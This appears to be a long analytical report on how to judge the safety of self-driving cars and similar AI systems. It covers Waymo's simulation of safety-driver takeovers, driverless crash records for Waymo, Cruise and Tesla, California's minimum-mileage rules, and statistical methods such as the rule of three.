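Waymo (2020), in an overview of its safety methods, explains that it also replays entire old logs with new software. This is quicker and covers far more miles, but simulating only the takeovers is more credible because the real software was driving the real car the rest of the time. Waymo also checks the simulator on a closed course, for example by comparing a simulated emergency stop with a real one. These checks can show that the simulated car behaves realistically, but they don't test whether the simulated people do.

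### Waymo's 47 contacts

The 2020 paper covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with safety drivers in 2019, and 65,000 miles without them between January 2019 and September 2020. The cars stayed on roads with speed limits of 45 miles an hour or less and did not drive without a safety driver in heavy rain or dust storms. Schwall and colleagues counted any touch as a contact, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a parked Waymo.

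They list 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated, although the cars actually had 20. The other 27 were disengagements that ended in contact only in simulation. In two of the 20 real events, the safety driver had taken over but could not avoid the contact, and the simulation suggested that it would have been moderately worse without the takeover. The researchers therefore counted these two events as simulated, which gives 18 and 29.

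One of the 20 real contacts happened with no driver on board. The supervised miles therefore had 19 real contacts, and the simulations add 27, for a total of 46. In the earlier algebra for crash rates, the supervised rate was 3.1 contacts per million miles, and h, the rate if nobody had stepped in, was about 7.5. If the drivers caused none of the 19 real contacts, they prevented about 59 percent of the 46.

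The simulations also change the kinds of contact in the record:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, with one vehicle crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist running into the car | 1 | 2 |
| Another vehicle reversing into the car | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The safety drivers prevented or softened 14 of the 15 angled contacts in their miles but only 2 of the 15 rear-end ones, so the actual contacts alone made being hit from behind look like the main risk to a Waymo. With the simulated events included, angled contacts are almost as common as rear-end ones. They are also more dangerous. On similar urban roads, angled collisions account for 24 percent of fatal crashes and rear-end collisions for 5 percent. This is a strong argument for simulation, because more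 supervised driving would have kept producing the same misleading mix of contacts.

None of the 47 events reached S2, the level above S1. Eight were serious enough to set off an air bag in one of the vehicles, and five of those eight were simulated. In the worst event, another driver turned left across the Waymo's path, and the simulated Waymo braked but had slowed by only 12 miles an hour when the vehicles collided.

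Nearly all the contacts, including the eight most serious, involved a mistake or traffic violation by someone else. Still, 27 of them were avoidable, since a safety driver facing the same situation avoided the contact. In four of these, another car tried to pass on the right as the Waymo slowed for a right turn. The safety driver took over all four times, while the simulated software turned into the other car. Schwall and colleagues caution that their safety drivers' results don't show how ordinary motorists would have done, because Waymo picks people with good driving records and they can give the road their full attention.

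### How much depends on other people's reactions?

More than 99.9 percent of disengagements led to no simulated contact, so the 27 prevented contacts imply at least 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. With so many disengagements, even a low error rate in the simulation could substantially change the estimated contact rate. If the simulation missed a contact in just one disengagement in a thousand, there would have been another 27 contacts, and the rate without a driver would be 12 per million miles rather than 7.5.

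A simulation can make such errors by giving every driver the same reaction. The models in the 2020 paper produce a single response to each situation, although real drivers vary and are sometimes looking at their phones. Suppose that in 1,000 similar disengagements the driver behind has 1.5 seconds to start braking. Most drivers take one second, but one in 20 takes more than 1.5. A model that always starts braking after one second would predict no contacts, when the right number is about 50. If the driver behind had only 0.9 seconds, the same model would predict 1,000 contacts, although some quick drivers would have stopped in time.

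Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that their results could be wrong in either direction and suggest assigning probabilities to a range of possible reactions. They call the simulations "informative, but not definitive". Waymo adds that pedestrians and cyclists are another source of uncertainty.

Some simulations also require a judgment about how a particular person would have reacted. In the one head-on event, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. The simulated Waymo braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 miles an hour. The researchers had assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or exhausted and would not react. This was a cautious assumption, since an alert driver might have avoided the collision.

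The procedure has a less obvious weakness that probably makes the count too low. The reaction models are used only when the recorded paths overlap, so they can remove a potential collision but cannot add one. Suppose another driver starts to merge into the Waymo, then swerves back after the safety driver brakes and sounds the horn. In the simulation, the Waymo does not brake, but the other car still follows its recorded path back into its own lane. The paths don't overlap, so the event counts as harmless, although the other driver might have kept coming without the horn.

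Recent studies that simulate traffic from scratch, rather than from a takeover, show how much the choice of model for the human driver can matter. In a pilot run for *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), researchers made a car brake in front of a simulated driver who followed a standard set of rules. The cars never touched, because the standard driver keeps a very large gap. To get realistic following distances, the researchers had to include drivers ranging from timid to aggressive.

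*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compared two ways of adding random variation to simulated driving. When the variation followed a bell curve, in which large deviations are extremely rare, the simulated cars, both human-driven and automated, crashed much less often than real ones. When it followed a distribution that allows more large deviations, the crash rates were statistically consistent with real data.

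Researchers can also adjust a simulation until it matches known crash statistics. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) does this by scaling how often simulated people make each kind of error, assuming for simplicity that crashes rise in proportion to errors. This makes the surrounding traffic more realistic, but the match with the statistics is no longer independent evidence that the simulation is right.

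*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025) has a similar problem. It tested a model of human reactions in three kinds of emergency, but the researchers set the model's parameters by hand to match what people did in two of them. The good fit in those two shows that the model can describe how people react, but is weak evidence that it can predict what they would do in a new situation.

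### What never enters the simulation

Waymo's simulations cover only the first few seconds after the takeover. This keeps them plausible, because the longer a simulation runs, the more it depends on invented behaviour. Late takeovers are therefore easier to simulate than early ones, since more behaviour has to be invented when a cautious safety driver steps in well before any danger.

The simulations also stop at the first impact. Schwall and colleagues defend this with police crash data, in which 99 percent of collisions between vehicles had either no second impact or one that was no worse than the first. But those data come overwhelmingly from human drivers, who usually stop after hitting someone. The Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian after the first impact, and a simulation that stopped there would have missed the dragging.

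A few seconds of simulation also can't show how long a car would have blocked a lane. Waymo assesses that separately. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that the company uses to approve a new release, one of which compares the predicted rate of improper stops and strandings with a target.

The simulation starts from a takeover, so it leaves out dangers that nobody noticed. This doesn't affect the count for miles already driven, because if the car got through safely while the safety driver did nothing, it would have done so alone. But it does affect predictions about future driving. Suppose a car misjudges a gap and turns in front of a truck, missing it by a foot, while the safety driver is looking the other way. The same mistake with slightly different timing would be a serious crash, but the near miss adds nothing to the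 simulated total. Waymo's current method should catch some of these cases, because its predicted collision rate draws on near-collisions as well as actual and simulated collisions.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Waymo published a description of every contact, with diagrams of the most serious, and invited other researchers to draw their own conclusions. However, its reaction models are proprietary, and it holds the logs. Readers can dispute the 47 contacts in the paper, but any that the simulation missed would be among the thousands of disengagements that Waymo judged harmless.

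### Did the prediction hold without a driver?

The 2020 paper includes a small test of its prediction. At the predicted rate of 7.5 contacts per million miles, the 65,000 driverless miles should have had about half a contact. There was one, when another car hit a Waymo from behind. One contact is consistent with the prediction, but also with a true rate several times higher or lower.

Waymo (2023) reported on a larger test, its first million miles without a driver. There were no reported injuries and 20 contacts, 18 of them minor and two serious enough to qualify for a federal crash database. The contact rate was more than two and a half times the prediction, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

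The two sets of miles were too different for this to show that the simulations missed more than half of the contacts. The prediction came from the suburbs east of Phoenix, while the driverless cars also worked around the clock in the densest parts of San Francisco and Phoenix, among crowds and double-parked cars, where there are far more chances for a low-speed scrape. The software had also changed since 2019, which should have lowered the rate if the updates were improvements.

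The two totals also don't measure quite the same thing, since more than half of the contacts behind the prediction were simulated and all 20 in the later report were real. Even a perfect simulation of takeovers estimates only h and leaves out n, the crashes that happen only when no human is present. If a car gets stuck and someone scrapes it while trying to squeeze past, that contact belongs to n. A safety driver would have moved the car within seconds, and the simulation would have ended too soon to include the scrape.

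According to Quartz, Waymo's cars later had 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers over more than 220 million miles. This record is much better evidence of the cars' safety than of the simulations' accuracy, because a car can be very safe even if its maker predicted the wrong crash rate.

To test the method properly, a company would publish a prediction for a particular software version in a particular city, remove the drivers, and compare the prediction with the results. Favarò and colleagues say Waymo does something close to this. It estimates a collision rate before each release and expects results from the road to confirm the estimate eventually. They also say no single method is enough to establish that a release is safe. But their paper gives no numerical targets or benchmarks, so outsiders cannot use it to check how accurate the predictions have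 been.

### Simulators that learn from driving logs

Developers are now building a different kind of simulator called a world model, an AI model that learns from recorded driving and generates video of how a scene might continue. According to Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Waymo has demonstrated one that takes a recorded drive and shows it along a different route.

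Zhang and colleagues argue that such models usually show what could happen in a similar scene rather than what would have happened in the recorded one. A typical model takes the scene up to the moment of choice, along with the alternative action, and generates a plausible future. It doesn't use the part of the log that records what happened next. If a red car pulled out of a side street two seconds after the takeover, the model may still generate a convincing video in which the street stays empty. Waymo's 2020 method avoids this problem because it keeps the recorded paths of other road users unless there is an overlap.

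Researchers cannot use real driving to check a model's prediction of what would have happened after a different action, because each moment happens only once. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a conventional driving simulator, in which they could run the same scene twice with different actions. Two leading types of world model failed to match the second run. Both did substantially better when the researchers gave them logged data from after the moment of choice. The test was an easy version of the task, because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

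The human backup can also influence world models through their training data. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that the drivers and safety operators who record driving data resolve most conflicts before anyone gets hurt. A model trained on those recordings learns from many dangerous situations, but almost all of them end well.

To measure the effect, the researchers took dashcam footage of 100 real crashes and gave each model a single frame from half a second before impact, along with the path the camera car took. One existing model generated a collision in 9 of the 100 cases and another in 12. In the rest, the camera car might slow down when it should have kept going, or the other vehicle might speed away or vanish. Using such a simulator to judge takeovers would be dangerous, because it would miss most of the crashes that safety drivers had prevented.

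The researchers then trained a new model on accident videos as well as ordinary driving, and it generated the collision in 86 of the 100 cases. It also generated collisions in 8 percent of harmless clips from the same collection of accident videos, compared with 2 percent for the older models. On ordinary driving footage, no model generated collisions more than 1 percent of the time.

The researchers built their model to help cars choose between possible actions, and for that purpose an occasional false alarm may be acceptable. False alarms matter more when counting prevented crashes, because harmless takeovers are much more common than dangerous ones. Suppose a company used a model with these error rates to judge 27,000 disengagements, of which 27 would have ended in contact. The model would correctly identify about 23 of the 27. With a false alarm rate of 8 percent, it would also wrongly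 predict contact in nearly 2,200 other cases, and even a rate of 1 percent would produce about 270 false alarms.

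## What did crash records show once the drivers were removed?

Waymo's cars have a strong crash record without drivers. Cruise's driverless cars crashed far more often than supervised cars in the same city, and Tesla's record is still too limited to judge. None of these results isolates the human backup's contribution, because the software, the roads or both differed between supervised and driverless miles.

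### San Francisco with and without drivers

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crashes in supervised and driverless driving on San Francisco's streets, excluding freeways. The supervised miles were driven from December 2019 to November 2022, and the driverless miles from March 2022 to August 2023.

| Fleet | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
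|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised cars from four companies | 9,206,603 | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | 994,842 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, unpaid rides | 461,045 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 266,021 | 17 | 63.9 |
| Uber's human drivers, 2020 | 139,048,544 | 2,158 | 15.5 |

Using the supervised crash rate to predict the driverless rates would have been about right for Waymo but would have underestimated Cruise's by a factor of nearly four. At the supervised rate, Cruise's driverless cars would have had about 11 crashes, but they had 44.

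Removing the driver may not account for the whole gap. The supervised figure combines Waymo, Cruise, Lyft and Zoox, so Cruise's supervised rate may have been well above the average. Broader reporting may also have raised the driverless counts, which relied largely on federal reports that then covered even trivial contacts. But it can't be the main explanation, because Waymo's driverless crashes came from the same reports and its driverless rate stayed close to the supervised average.

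The reported rates of injury crashes, however, were similar. About 23 of the supervised crashes involved a reported injury, or 2.5 per million miles. Cruise's driverless cars had two such crashes, or 2.8 per million miles. Two crashes are too few to support a conclusion, and Chen and Shladover warn that the supervised reports probably missed some injuries. Still, many of Cruise's extra crashes may have been minor.

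A later study, *Rise of the machines*, allows a comparison of crash severity within each company. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), read federal reports on 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They kept only crashes on public roads with the automation in use, and judged which of these a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The supervised figures below are each company's total from the study minus its driverless count.

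| Company | Serious enough to report, supervised | Serious enough to report, driverless |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 25 of 116 (22%) | 64 of 372 (17%) |
| Cruise | 9 of 29 (31%) | 41 of 112 (37%) |

Neither company's share changed by more than chance could explain. The crashes that safety drivers failed to prevent were therefore about as serious as those that happened without a safety driver. These shares don't measure either fleet's crash rate per mile.

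### Waymo's record without drivers

In early 2020, only 5 to 10 percent of the rides Waymo provided were driverless, according to Schwall and colleagues. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes their crash rates beside a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
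|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An air bag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals are approximate because they are calculated from the crash counts that Waymo's percentages imply (about 3, 183 and 80) and treat the human benchmark as exact. The serious-injury interval is the widest because it depends on only about three crashes. Waymo does not yet have enough miles for a useful comparison of fatal crashes alone.

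Waymo takes its own crash counts from its federal reports and the human counts from state police records. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and leaves freeways out of the human benchmark. It then adjusts that benchmark for unreported crashes and for location. It assumes that police never hear about 32 percent of human injury crashes, which raises the benchmark for crashes with any injury by almost half. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since crowded districts have more crashes per mile.

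The choice of human benchmark affects the comparison more than statistical error does. Teoh and colleagues used human crash rates for whole urban areas and did not add unreported crashes. Their human injury crash rate for San Francisco was 1.27 per million miles, compared with 6.71 in Waymo's benchmark. They still found that over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers (95 percent interval, 60 to 75 percent) and 81 percent fewer injury crashes (68 to 89 percent).

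Waymo's own injury rate of 0.67 is 55 percent lower than the IIHS human rate of 1.49 for all the cities in its study. This comparison is deliberately harsh on Waymo, because Waymo's rate includes minor injuries that police might never hear about. There is therefore little doubt that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate, though how much lower is uncertain.

The advantage varies by place and type of crash. Teoh and colleagues found a 76 percent reduction in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, and no reduction in Austin, where Waymo had driven little by then. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often, although that difference could be due to chance.

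Empty cars make the injury figures look somewhat better because they have nobody inside to hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. In the IIHS study, 81 percent of the police-reportable crashes of empty Waymo cars caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent for occupied ones. Empty cars can't explain the whole reduction in injury crashes, because air bags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and air bag crashes fell by about as much.

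The human benchmark also includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for judging whether Waymo's cars make the roads safer than they are now, but sober, attentive drivers would be a higher standard. Because Waymo combines data from all its software releases, the totals cannot show whether any one release was worse than average.

The driverless crashes provide a partial check on Waymo's 2020 simulations, which suggested that angled collisions would be almost as common as rear-end ones if nobody took over. Among the 64 police-reportable crashes through 2024, Teoh and colleagues counted 23 angled and 19 front-to-rear. This fits the prediction fairly well, although screening for severity probably raised the angled share. But Waymo's injury data through June 2026 show far fewer crashes between vehicles at intersections (15) than front-to-rear crashes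 (88). The two studies define their categories differently, and the software has changed since 2020, so it isn't clear whether the simulations overstated the risk or Waymo fixed the problem.

Waymo's results also show that a system can be safe even when the supervised evidence for it is weak. Waymo's supervised miles could not have established that its cars would be safe alone, and its prediction of minor contacts was too low, yet the cars crash much less often than people do. The 271 million driverless miles are better evidence because they measure h + n directly, so nobody has to estimate how many mistakes a safety driver would have caught.

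Other companies' driverless fleets are harder to assess because most publish little or no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human-driven vehicles, which requires only crash reports. The paper acknowledges that this method cannot show how often a fleet crashes. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of a driverless fleet's total, that could mean the fleet is good at intersections, or that it has the usual number of intersection crashes and many more of other kinds.

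### Tesla with and without monitors

By mid-February 2026, about eight months after its Austin service opened, Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes to federal regulators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Outside estimates based on Tesla's charts put the distance driven at about 800,000 miles. Tesla began removing monitors from a few cars on 22 January, so the cars drove nearly all of those miles with a monitor on board.

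*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles through September. Motorhead is a newsletter critical of Tesla that works from the federal filings.

| Tesla robotaxis | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly with monitors, to early 2026 | 14 | About 800,000 | About 17.5 |
| Driverless, January to September 2026 | 24 | Nearly 2 million | About 12 |

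On these figures, the crash rate fell by about a third after the monitors left, although with so few crashes, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Motorhead counts 19 crashes with monitors in all, but there is no matching mileage for this larger total.

The accuracy of the monitored rate depends on the mileage estimate. Tesla's fleet had covered 250,000 miles in Texas by October 2025, so to reach 800,000 by early 2026 it would have had to drive many more miles per month than before. If the actual total was 500,000, the monitored rate was 28 crashes per million miles.

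Even with exact mileage, nobody outside Tesla could tell how many crashes the monitors prevented. They may have prevented very few, in which case removing them made little difference. If they prevented half, the cars would have crashed about 35 times per million miles on their own in the first period, and the software must have improved by about two-thirds for the rate to fall to 12 in the second. Both accounts fit the published numbers, but they have very different implications for a company that wants to remove monitors in another city.

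Tesla also chose which cars lost their monitors first. A cautious company would start with its most reliable software on its easiest streets. The driverless cars would then have a lower crash rate than the monitored ones, even if monitors were preventing many crashes. The bias could reverse later, as the driverless fleet moves onto busier roads.

The monthly figures are also hard to interpret. Motorhead counted three driverless crashes a month from May to July, then nine in August and six in September, and treats the increase as a sign of worsening safety. But Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised* that by August Tesla's Austin fleet appeared to be running unsupervised. More driverless miles would produce more driverless crashes even if the cars had become safer.

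On 22 July, Tesla's head of AI told investors that the fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Yet the federal filings include six driverless crashes in May and June and three more in July. Depending on how many of the July crashes happened before the call, the fleet had between six and nine crashes by then, or roughly 16 to 24 per million miles.

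Tesla's claim is consistent with its filings only if "notable" excludes some of the crashes it had to report. That use of the word is defensible because a reportable crash can involve just over $1,000 of damage, and the one driverless crash that sent someone to hospital appears to have happened in August or September. But an investor who heard the claim would not have learned of any crashes.

Together, the July and September mileage figures imply that the fleet drove about 1.6 million miles in ten weeks and had 15 to 18 crashes, or roughly 10 per million miles. The crash rate would then have fallen even though the monthly count rose. But the fleet's driverless mileage would also have had to rise from an average of about 15,000 miles a week to 160,000. The fleet may have expanded that quickly, or the two figures may not count the same miles.

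### Tesla's crashes under remote driving

Motorhead also found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving the robotaxi, and judged Tesla to be at fault in all of them. Three happened after Tesla began removing monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took control. The report on the other crash does not include the reason the car needed a remote driver.

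These crashes show that a record can be hard to sort into supervised and unsupervised driving. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five, and two of the reports did not mark that a remote operator was involved, so only the written accounts reveal it. If the 24 driverless crashes include the three recent cases, a person was steering in one of every eight. An analyst measuring the software's driving would leave out the crashes in which a person was steering. An analyst measuring the safety of the whole service would keep them and count them in n, because a safety driver at the wheel would have driven the stuck car out.

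Two of the five crashes happened before Tesla began removing monitors. A monitor in the passenger seat may not have been able to drive the car, so Tesla still needed remote drivers then. This made the supervised record more informative in one respect, because it revealed a risk that a safety driver in the driver's seat would have hidden.

Motorhead found no case of remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. Those companies use remote assistance instead.

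### Aurora's trucks

In spring 2025, Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks, the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, asked for someone in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed and put an observer in the seat, who was not there to drive, but said its system did not need one.

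Miles driven with such an observer are hard to classify. If the observer can reach the brake in time to prevent a crash, the truck is supervised, even if the company calls the miles driverless. Aurora could make these miles stronger evidence by publishing a log of every time an observer touched the controls. If the log contained no interventions, q would be zero over those miles, and the crash record would describe the truck's own driving.

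Robotaxi records are a poor guide to how often driverless trucks would cause trouble when they stop or break down, because a truck takes longer to stop than a car and is harder to move once it has broken down. US rules also require a trucker who stops on the shoulder of a highway to put out warning devices. An observer on board could do that or tell the police what had happened, but a truck with no one aboard needs another way to do both.

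### The missing comparison

No company appears to have published crash rates for the same software on the same roads with and without a human backup. The closest comparison may be a study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, which separated miles with a safety driver from miles without one. Waymo (2023) reported that its driverless cars had no injury claims in more than 3.8 million miles. They had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers. But that rate is based on only about three claims, and Chen and Shladover point out that the study combined San Francisco and Phoenix, two very different places to drive.

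The California DMV has published each company's supervised and driverless test miles separately, so someone could make a rougher comparison using Waymo's two crash rates in one city over the same year. The software or the streets would probably still differ, because once a company trusts a release to drive alone, it has more reason to use its safety drivers to test newer software or unfamiliar streets.

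Even that is usually impossible outside California. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that federal rules do not require companies to report their mileage or whether a person was on board during those miles. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month and place, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately. Analysts could then compare supervised and driverless driving in the same city and season, though not on the same software version.

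A company could match all three by running an experiment. After deciding that a release was safe to drive alone, it would put safety drivers in a randomly chosen half of its cars and send both halves to the same streets. The difference between the two crash rates would be hq + n − b, the total effect of removing the driver. If the rates were close to Waymo's 2019 figures of 3.1 contacts per million miles with supervision and a predicted 7.5 without it, each half would have to drive about 4 million miles to give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so the experiment might take only a few weeks.

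The main cost would be the drivers' wages. This experiment would add a human backup to cars that would otherwise have none, unlike one in which safety drivers were told not to intervene.

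## How much evidence is enough to remove the human, and how can it be gathered?

A randomized comparison of supervised and driverless cars can begin only after a company has decided that its system is safe enough to drive alone. The evidence needed for that decision depends on which event the company wants to rule out and how rare that event has to be. A few hundred thousand miles can show that a car has fewer minor crashes than a typical city driver, but showing the same for deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles.

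### The rule of three

Suppose each trial, which could be a mile or a prescription, has the same chance p of ending badly, whatever happened in the others. The chance that N trials in a row all end well is:

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

This chance falls to 5 percent when pN is 2.996. So if N trials have passed without an event, the 95 percent upper bound on p is about:

3/N

If N trials pass without an event, the 95 percent upper bound on the event rate is about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 such trials, the bound is 1 in 100. If the true rate were above the bound, there would be at most a 5 percent chance of such a clean record. The probability that the rate is below the bound need not be 95 percent, because it also depends on what was known about the system beforehand. One event raises the bound to about 4.7/N, so a company that has a single crash must drive over 50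 percent more miles in total to make the same claim.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this reasoning to road deaths. Zhao and colleagues recount the result. Human drivers in the US had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, so an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that its fatality rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

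On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly", because 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND was asking whether test driving could justify allowing a new vehicle into mass operation, which is a different task from judging a fleet that has already operated on a large scale. A fleet of 100,000 cars is the mass operation that the testing was supposed to justify. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles by the end of June 2026, which is close to RAND's lower figure, but they took several years and used many software releases to do it.

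The RAND figures also assume that the system drove the miles without a human backup. A clean supervised record puts an upper bound only on h(1 − q), the rate of potential crashes that the safety driver fails to prevent. If drivers catch 90 percent of potentially fatal mistakes, a company would need 2.75 billion supervised miles without a fatality to make the same claim about the system alone.

### California's minimum mileage

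The California DMV requires far less driving than this. Its 2026 rules set a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each permit stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. If a car completes the minimum without a crash, the upper bound on its crash rate is one per 16,700 miles, or 60 per million miles. For a heavy truck, it is one per 167,000 miles.

Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco had almost exactly 60 crashes per million miles. A fleet with that crash rate would have about a 5 percent chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash, compared with 46 percent for a fleet that crashed as often as Uber's human drivers in the same city. So 50,000 miles without a crash is fairly good evidence that a system is not as bad as Cruise's, provided nobody was correcting its mistakes. If safety drivers prevented three-quarters of the crashes, a fleet as bad as Cruise's would complete the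 distance without a crash nearly half the time.

The second stage provides better evidence, although the required mileage is the same, because its miles measure h + n directly. Mondaq's *Californian autonomous vehicles get a revised regulatory load* explains that, under the original proposal, a car meant to run without a driver had to complete its 50,000 miles under a driverless testing permit before its maker could apply for deployment.

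The California DMV's last draft of its rules before adoption (California DMV, 2026) lets truck developers count up to 400,000 miles driven in other states, as long as they drive another 100,000 in the California conditions where the truck will operate. A company that wants to extend its driverless testing to new conditions must first drive another 25,000 miles there with safety drivers, or 250,000 for heavy trucks. Before any road testing, a company must test under controlled conditions that imitate the intended roads as closely as practicable.

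While the state was drafting the rules, the carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), objected to a common mileage minimum, arguing that some systems and operating conditions need more testing than others. That is true, and a good reason to treat the minimum as an entry requirement and not as proof of safety.

Most of the argument for removing the driver has to come from the safety case. The draft calls for the company to describe how its testing covers dangerous situations that nobody has identified, how long signals take to travel between the car and remote staff, and how it rehearses its response to incidents. The California DMV may ask outside experts to review the safety case, but its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that this approach "preserves the self-certification model", so the company still certifies its own vehicle.

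Other industries have had to decide how much to rely on statistics. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes the requirement in civil aviation that a catastrophic failure have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. Western aviation regulators therefore ask developers to show that they followed demanding engineering practices, rather than to prove statistically that software meets the target. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for good practice and for independent checks that include statistical testing, though usually for systems with less extreme targets. California also combines the two kinds of evidence, but its minimum mileage is too low to provide much statistical evidence.

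### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's 2026 trial of AI prescription renewals, run with the company Doctronic, has a similar threshold. Physicians reportedly review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI renews prescriptions in that class without such a review. If they find no errors in those 250, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.2 percent, or 120 wrong renewals per 10,000.

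A physician's review can be more informative than a safety driver's supervision because the AI system has already made its decision when the physician sees it. Every error the physician recognizes counts toward h, and the patient is not harmed. A safety driver often has to step in before it is clear what the car would have done.

The bound still depends on the share of errors physicians recognize. If they notice 80 percent, 250 clean reviews count as only 200, and the bound rises to 1.5 percent. Rare dangers are a bigger problem, because a drug interaction that affects one patient in 2,000 has only about a 12 percent chance of appearing among the first 250 patients.

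Counting each drug class separately is a sensible precaution because one class could have a much higher error rate than the others. Ten classes with no errors would give 2,500 clean renewals and a combined bound of 0.12 percent, but that bound would apply only to the average across classes.

### Counting what was known before the test

The rule of three uses only the test record. A company also knows how it built the system and how the system performed in simulation or on a test track. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the record. It starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as results arrive. But a standard calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify a prior that detailed. An analyst who picks a convenient prior may make the estimate too optimistic without noticing.

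Zhao and colleagues' method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the system already meets an ambitious engineering goal, a failure rate of ε or lower. The researchers then use the prior that gives the least favourable answer while remaining consistent with that statement.

For a record with no failures, the least favourable prior has only two possibilities. Either the system just meets the goal, or its failure rate is a shade above p, the limit the company is trying to prove. A rate just above the limit is the kind of bad rate that driving is least likely to expose. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the system is within the limit is at least:

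θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the company wants to show that its cars have no more fatalities per mile than human drivers, and the goal is a rate 100 times lower. Suppose the assessor starts out 90 percent confident that the cars meet the goal, or odds of 9 to 1. Over 69 million miles, cars slightly worse than human drivers would have a 47 percent chance of no fatality, while cars that meet the goal would have a 99 percent chance. Driving that far without a fatality therefore roughly doubles the odds, to 19 to 1, or 95 percent confidence.

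The 10 and 90 percent rows below come from Zhao and colleagues, and the other two follow from the same formula.

| Confidence before road testing that the goal is met | Fatality-free miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

With 50 percent prior confidence, the company needs almost the same amount of road testing as RAND calculated. At 95 percent, it needs none, because the assessor was already sure enough before testing began. The method therefore depends on having good reasons for the prior.

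Zhao and colleagues suggest that a separate safety system could supply some of those reasons. If its only job is to detect an obstacle and stop the car, engineers may be able to verify it by conventional methods, without verifying the machine learning that does the driving. An assessor could also look at how often similar systems, checked in similar ways, later proved free of dangerous faults.

Past software failures are a reason for caution about such confidence. Bishop and colleagues point out that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Expert teams had developed and checked both systems at great expense.

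### Removing the driver as a change of conditions

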